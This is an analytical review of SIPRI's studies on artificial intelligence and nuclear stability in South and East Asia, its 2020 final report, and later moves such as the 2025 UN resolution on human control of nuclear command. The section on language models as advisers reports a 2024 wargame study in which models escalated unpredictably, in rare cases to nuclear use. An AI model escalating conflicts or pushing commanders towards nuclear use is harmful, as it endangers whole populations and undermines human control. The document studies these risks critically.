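Topychkanov thinks that the narrow cold-war idea of stability may still fit South Asia. However, India and Pakistan have small arsenals and a common border, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States had huge arsenals and mostly faced each other across great distances. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that a missile between neighbours would arrive sooner, leaving less time to think, but that radioactive fallout might reach the attacker's own territory.

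Concern about automation arose in South Asia before either India or Pakistan had declared itself a nuclear power. Topychkanov quotes an Indian minister who told the Conference on Disarmament in 1988 that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

The contributors to the South Asian volume expected AI to play a part in a crisis that had started for other reasons. They did not think that it would cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. A crisis might begin as the Pulwama crisis did, with a bombing and then air strikes by both sides, and escalate to a large ground war, a threat to use nuclear weapons, and their use.

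AI could affect every step of escalation from a bombing to nuclear use. After a bombing, software might sort through messages and images to help decide who was responsible, and an error could lead to a reprisal against the wrong target. Drones would let a government strike without risking a pilot, which could make the first reprisal easier to order. In a larger war, AI-assisted surveillance might find nuclear launchers even if commanders were looking only for conventional ones. As the conflict escalated further, warning systems and AI advisers could influence the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

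Topychkanov considered two dangers more immediate than the rest. One was false alarms from immature sensors. The other was autonomous platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a country under attack could not tell which kind was coming. Neither danger requires very advanced AI, and a poor system may be more dangerous than a good one if officers trust it too much.

Saima Aman Sial, writing from Pakistan's perspective, fears that AI would strengthen India's capacity for counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Li makes the same argument about the United States and China, but India and Pakistan are neighbours and have smaller arsenals. Pakistan could respond by dispersing its weapons or readying them sooner, and India might read either step as preparation for an attack.

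Sial adds that Pakistan's beliefs about Indian AI may matter more than India's actual capabilities. This is reasonable because a government must plan on its own estimate, and both countries reveal little. Evidence that India's programmes are modest would therefore not refute her argument. Testing it would require evidence of whether Pakistan's planners attribute such abilities to India and change their forces as a result.

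India replies that it also has to deter China. A satellite or long-range missile that India acquires with China in mind can also be useful against Pakistan. So India may see itself as catching up with China while Pakistan sees India pulling ahead, and both can be sincere. An agreement between only India and Pakistan would not address China, which is the reason India gives for much of its build-up.

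The authors also saw stabilising uses for AI. It could improve early warning and help guard nuclear weapons against theft or sabotage, and a government that felt more secure as a result might be less easily alarmed. Physical protection is perhaps the strongest example, because guarding a weapons store more closely does little to threaten another country's missiles.

Since then, India and Pakistan have fought a short war with many more drones. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

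Neither country used a nuclear weapon, which fits the contributors' view that such technology would not by itself cause a nuclear war. But this is only one case, and the fighting stopped after four days. Many drones also follow a set route or a pilot's commands, so the number used is little evidence about the effects of AI. The strike at Rawalpindi is more relevant to Sial's argument than the drones are, because Pakistan could have mistaken an attack on an ordinary military target there for the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

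The war in Ukraine is a closer example of AI-enabled weapons reaching nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine mentions drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, whereas a country with a small arsenal might have reacted differently to losing part of it.

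### Language models as advisers

The two volumes came out before armed forces could ask a general-purpose language model for advice. The Chinese military has since sought servers to run such models in a command system. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three uses of decision-support software: describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. Even a system that only describes a situation can push a commander towards escalation through the words it uses or the information it leaves out.

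The contributors are particularly worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. This problem is older than machine learning, but a fluent model can make it worse because its answers can seem better informed than they are. The contributors also think AI is better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out what an opponent intends, which is often the more important question in a nuclear crisis.

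Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, saying that language models often chose more escalatory options in fictional international crises than human participants did. But models played all of the countries in that experiment, so it offers no direct comparison with people. It did find that the models tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Those models are now old, and a game with invented countries is very different from a staff officer checking a draft. The result is a good reason to test newer models before giving them such work, but it doesn't show how likely they are to start a war.

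The risk from bad AI advice also depends on how many people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can decide alone, while Chernavskikh and Palayer say that China may require a collective decision. A group has more chances to catch a bad recommendation, unless its members all rely on the same AI system.

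## From regional proposals to the 2020 final report

### Proposals from East Asia

Nishida Michiru, the Japanese disarmament official, says that for arms control to succeed, governments must be able to define what they are limiting clearly enough to distinguish it from everything else, and to verify that others comply. A ballistic missile meets both conditions fairly well because it is a distinct object that inspectors can count. AI meets them poorly because the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or search for missile launchers, and a government can copy or delete it in seconds. Nishida recognises this difficulty, but he thinks AI can help inspectors as well as hinder them.

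He therefore places military uses of AI on a spectrum from defensive to offensive. He sees more promise in defensive uses such as early warning than in offensive nuclear forces or attacks on an opponent's nuclear command. The spectrum is a sensible place to start, but some systems fit at both ends. Software that combines satellite and radar data to warn of a launch might also help an attacker find the launcher beforehand, as Li Xiang fears.

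Vadim Kozyulin, one of the Russian contributors, would rather adapt existing agreements. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, states in Europe, North America and Central Asia exchange information about their armed forces and give notice of large exercises. Kozyulin suggests extending it to armed drones, both remotely operated and autonomous, and thinks that similar measures might later suit East Asia. An inspector usually can't tell from the outside whether a pilot or a program controls a drone, so covering both kinds avoids a serious problem. But the agreement would then do very little to limit AI or reveal anything about it.

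Kozyulin thought a political declaration would be the easiest first step, with verification and legal obligations to follow. Governments could borrow wording for the declaration from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or British doctrine on drones.

Li wanted China and the United States to tell each other how they intended to use AI in strategic weapons, and to recognise their mutual vulnerability, meaning that each would accept that the other could retaliate. The United States would then have less reason to use better reconnaissance for a first strike. Li doubted that this would happen soon, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review took a strongly negative view of China and Russia.

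Exchanging information is awkward for China because it protects its missiles by hiding them. It could explain its intentions without disclosing where its launchers are, but the United States would then have to take much of the explanation on trust. An exchange between only the two countries would also leave out US allies. Arie Koichi, the Japanese officer, wanted Japan and South Korea to take part in consultations on these technologies.

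Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, the South Korean nuclear engineers, made the most specific proposal. They wanted the preparatory committee for the 2020 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, to discuss nuclear-powered autonomous weapons such as Russia's Poseidon. A Poseidon would destroy its own reactor along with its target, whereas a ballistic missile drops its spent stages before its warhead explodes. Hwang and Kim expected the reactor's destruction to cause much greater and longer-lasting contamination. Their proposal easily meets Nishida's first condition, because a reactor-powered torpedo is hard to confuse with anything else. However, it would not cover a similar weapon without a reactor, no matter how autonomous that weapon was.

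### Proposals from South Asia

Two essays in the South Asian volume, both by Sri Lankans, are mainly about remedies. Yanitra Kumaraguru argues for a pre-emptive legal ban on the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Malinda Meegoda prefers measures that neighbours could adopt themselves, including nuclear risk-reduction centres and an agreement on incidents at sea.

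Both of Meegoda's ideas have Cold War models. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding with or harassing one another at sea. In 1987 they agreed to open centres that would notify each other of events such as missile tests.

Rules for incidents at sea could also be useful for drones. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later. Boulanin and colleagues note that this did little harm to relations, and that seizing a crewed submarine would have had very different consequences. The two governments settled the incident without special rules, but governments already in a crisis might have found that harder.

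Kumaraguru's proposed ban would have more legal force and could bind countries outside the region. But Kozyulin considered a pre-emptive ban a distant prospect, and governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 without agreeing whether to regulate them. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would also not cover much of what worried the other contributors, such as software that finds missile launchers or gives false warnings. Meegoda's measures wouldn't remove such software either, but they would give officials a way to ask about an alarming event before responding.

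Topychkanov found the same split among the contributors as a whole. Most wanted South Asian states to act early. Some favoured a binding international agreement on military AI, while others thought regional transparency and confidence-building were more feasible. The second group wanted to begin with a dialogue on nuclear doctrines and capabilities that would include AI. Topychkanov considered this relatively realistic because unofficial security talks among China, India and Pakistan had already gone well.

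India and Pakistan have made several agreements of the more modest kind. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Later agreements require them to give notice of large military exercises (1991), ballistic missile tests (2005) and accidents involving nuclear weapons (2007). Topychkanov objects that their agreements lack verification.

The existing agreements can work without verification partly because violations are often easy to see. An attack on a reactor is obvious, and radar can detect an unannounced missile test. But if a state broke a promise to keep AI out of a warning system, the other side might never find out. The agreements are therefore a good model for giving notice of drone exercises but a poor one for limiting software.

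### How SIPRI produced the final report

The three volumes' editors wrote the final report with Su Fei and Moa Peldán Carlsson, a research assistant at SIPRI. They used the discussions at the three regional workshops and the New York meeting, and collected their own data on the eight declared nuclear-armed states. They left out Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The report has no country studies of Japan and South Korea because neither has nuclear weapons, although five of the East Asian volume's 13 authors came from those countries.

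For each nuclear-armed state, Boulanin and colleagues tabulated what was known about AI in early warning, command, weapon delivery and related areas. The evidence for North Korea was thin. Its table is supposed to cover the country's "nuclear deterrence architecture", but it relies heavily on the university papers that Su had already described in the East Asian volume. Boulanin and colleagues reason that such papers can count as evidence of military applications because the state strictly controls all advanced research. This inference is weak, because state control makes it easier for the army to use a paper but doesn't show that it has done so. They acknowledge that no public source showed North Korea applying machine learning or autonomy to nuclear weapons.

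### What became of the regional findings

| Regional finding | Treatment in the final report | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be an equaliser | Changed into a conditional claim about the balance between rivals | ix–x, 139 |
| Some states fear false negatives most | Present indirectly in the escalation chapter, which gives more attention to false alarms | 107, 112–115 |
| Beliefs about a rival's AI can be enough to cause harm | Adopted as a main finding | 109–113, 139 |
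| AI in non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces | Adopted, with doubts about submarines | 105–108 |
| Regional dialogue should come first | Broadened into talks at several levels and across regions | 125–127, 133, 140–141 |

In the 2020 final report, Boulanin and colleagues turned the hope that AI would help weaker states into a more general claim. They expect AI to be destabilising where it widens a gap between rivals, and possibly stabilising where a weaker state uses it to catch up. This is plausible for two countries, but harder to apply to three, such as India, Pakistan and China. They accept that calculations become more complex when several nuclear-armed states deter one another, but don't offer a way to make them.

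The 2020 final report is consistent with the regional authors' views on perceptions. It lists five ways a state might react to a rival's AI before the rival has deployed any. The state could join a race for AI, expand its nuclear arsenal, abandon a restrained doctrine, put its weapons on higher alert or automate its launch policy. The report describes the last as unlikely for any major nuclear power. The finding was not only regional, since Jean-Marc Rickli had made a similar point in the Euro-Atlantic volume.

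The final report gives less weight to the fear of missing an attack. Its leading example of accidental escalation is a modern version of the 1983 Soviet false alarm, which participants in Stockholm and New York found particularly relevant. The report mentions Chinese and Russian worries about a fast conventional strike on command systems. But it proposes that no government should decide to launch based on a single source and that different sensors and algorithms should check one another, which would mainly guard against false alarms.

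Requiring two sensors to agree before believing a warning can make missed attacks more likely. Suppose that two sensors make independent errors, and that each misses 5 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a government believes only warnings that both sensors give, it will have a false alarm on one day in a million, but it will miss nearly 10 per cent of attacks. If it believes either sensor, it will miss only 0.25 per cent of attacks but have about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. A government that is confident its missiles would survive an attack can wait for both sensors to agree. China's experts doubted that its missiles would survive, so this safeguard would be more attractive to China if it also had more survivable forces.

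Boulanin and colleagues discuss the danger from non-nuclear weapons at length, but their section on remote sensing concerns submarines, whereas Li worried mainly about land-based mobile missiles. They report that naval specialists were extremely sceptical that drones would make the oceans transparent, because water distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could still watch narrow passages that submarines have to use, which would matter most to countries with only a few missile submarines, such as China and India.

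The final report expresses less concern about South Asia than the regional volume. Topychkanov had counted dual-capable autonomous platforms among the region's more immediate dangers in that volume. In the final report, he and his co-authors wrote that a misread drone was "not currently a credible scenario" for nuclear escalation in the region (p. 117). One reason was that India and Pakistan had only begun to adopt armed drones, and another was that they had kept the 2019 crisis from becoming nuclear. The first reason no longer holds, since the two countries attacked each other with drones in May 2025. The second is a little stronger because they again avoided nuclear use.

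### The recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues recommend that governments raise awareness of the risks, become more open about their AI, cooperate on shared problems and agree on concrete limits. They also support older ideas for reducing nuclear risk. They call a no-first-use pledge by every nuclear-armed state one of the most effective measures, although some Russian and American workshop participants disagreed. China and India already had no-first-use policies, but Pakistan did not. Boulanin and colleagues note that Pakistan's posture allows for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack, so a pledge would require it to give up an option it relies on against India's stronger conventional forces.

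Among the recommendations, greater openness best addresses the regional authors' concerns. States could publish their policies on military AI, name an official whom other governments can contact, explain what limits they put on AI in nuclear forces, and announce tests or seabed surveys that a rival might misread. These steps respond to Saima Aman Sial's concern about Pakistani beliefs and Li's wish to know American intentions. However, publication does not always reassure, and the authors themselves treat national AI strategies as evidence that a race may have begun.

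The proposal to cooperate on AI safety is more general, but it resembles a suggestion by Cai Cuihong, who wanted countries to work together to study the weaknesses of AI systems. In 2020 nobody had a reliable way to prove that a machine-learning system was safe enough for nuclear use, so every government would benefit from better tests. Governments might also develop a way for underwater vehicles to identify one another as friend or foe, though the authors considered this less likely. One obstacle to cooperation is that a government that discovers a weakness in a rival's system may prefer to exploit it.

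AI could also help with arms control by searching satellite images for undeclared nuclear activity or picking out a nuclear test from seismic data. This idea came largely from the Euro-Atlantic volume, and using such software would make Nishida's second condition easier to meet for nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point out that inspectors would have little good training data, that they might not understand how the software reached its answer, and that a state could feed it false data. An accused government would have good reason to reject a finding that the inspectors couldn't explain.

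The clearest of the concrete limits is a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Participants at all the workshops were uncomfortable with the idea of such a system. A ban would meet Nishida's first condition reasonably well but not his second, because inspectors would have to read the code, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. The report suggests doing without verification, as in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but that precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention. A ban could still be worthwhile because governments have their own reasons not to let a faulty program start a nuclear war.

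The final report's recommendations leave out some of the regional proposals. Boulanin and colleagues do not ask the United States to recognise mutual vulnerability with China. They also reject the NPT review, which Hwang and Kim had chosen, as a venue for detailed discussion of AI, because its agenda is crowded and its diplomats may lack technical knowledge. Among UN bodies, they prefer the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. They list several regional forums, including the ASEAN Regional Forum, whose members include both Koreas, Japan, China, India and Pakistan. But they do not choose one, which leaves the proposed South Asian dialogue without a specific venue.

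### What governments have done since

Governments have made the most progress on human control. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States told the delayed NPT review conference that they would keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The United States put the same language into an early version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023. SIPRI reports that the United States removed the passage before opening the declaration to other states that November, because its allies thought the subject needed much more discussion.

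In 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI that restored the language in its "Blueprint for Action". Over 60 countries endorsed the document, but China did not. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a partial step towards the understanding Li had wanted, but it did not mention the use of AI to find missiles, his main concern, and it provided no way to check compliance.

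The First Committee then took up the matter, as Boulanin and colleagues had hoped. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, this was the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

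*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear weapon states abstained or voted against the UN General Assembly resolution. China withheld its support only a year after Xi had accepted the principle of human control in Lima. The vote doesn't show that China had changed its mind, because a state can support human control and still object to a text for other reasons, such as its language on disarmament. In India, ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) called the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

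The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which provides for informal exchanges in Geneva, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. North Korea, Russia and the United States were among the five opponents, while China, India, Pakistan, Japan and South Korea neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation feared that the resolution would lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI. Regional governments seem more willing to discuss military AI in general than to accept demands about their nuclear forces, but talks without the United States could do little to solve Li's central problem.

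SIPRI has returned to several of the project's themes. Its *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) covers both false positives and false negatives, and warns that a state may adopt AI for fear of being left behind. In a related paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Su Fei, Chernavskikh and Wan point out that no governance framework exists specifically for AI in nuclear systems. They want governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and set guidelines for how much AI to integrate, and in what form.

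SIPRI found that states still do not agree on what human control means. Neither the Lima statement nor the Assembly's demand clearly rules out the command post that Kozyulin imagined in 2019, where an officer does little more than press start.
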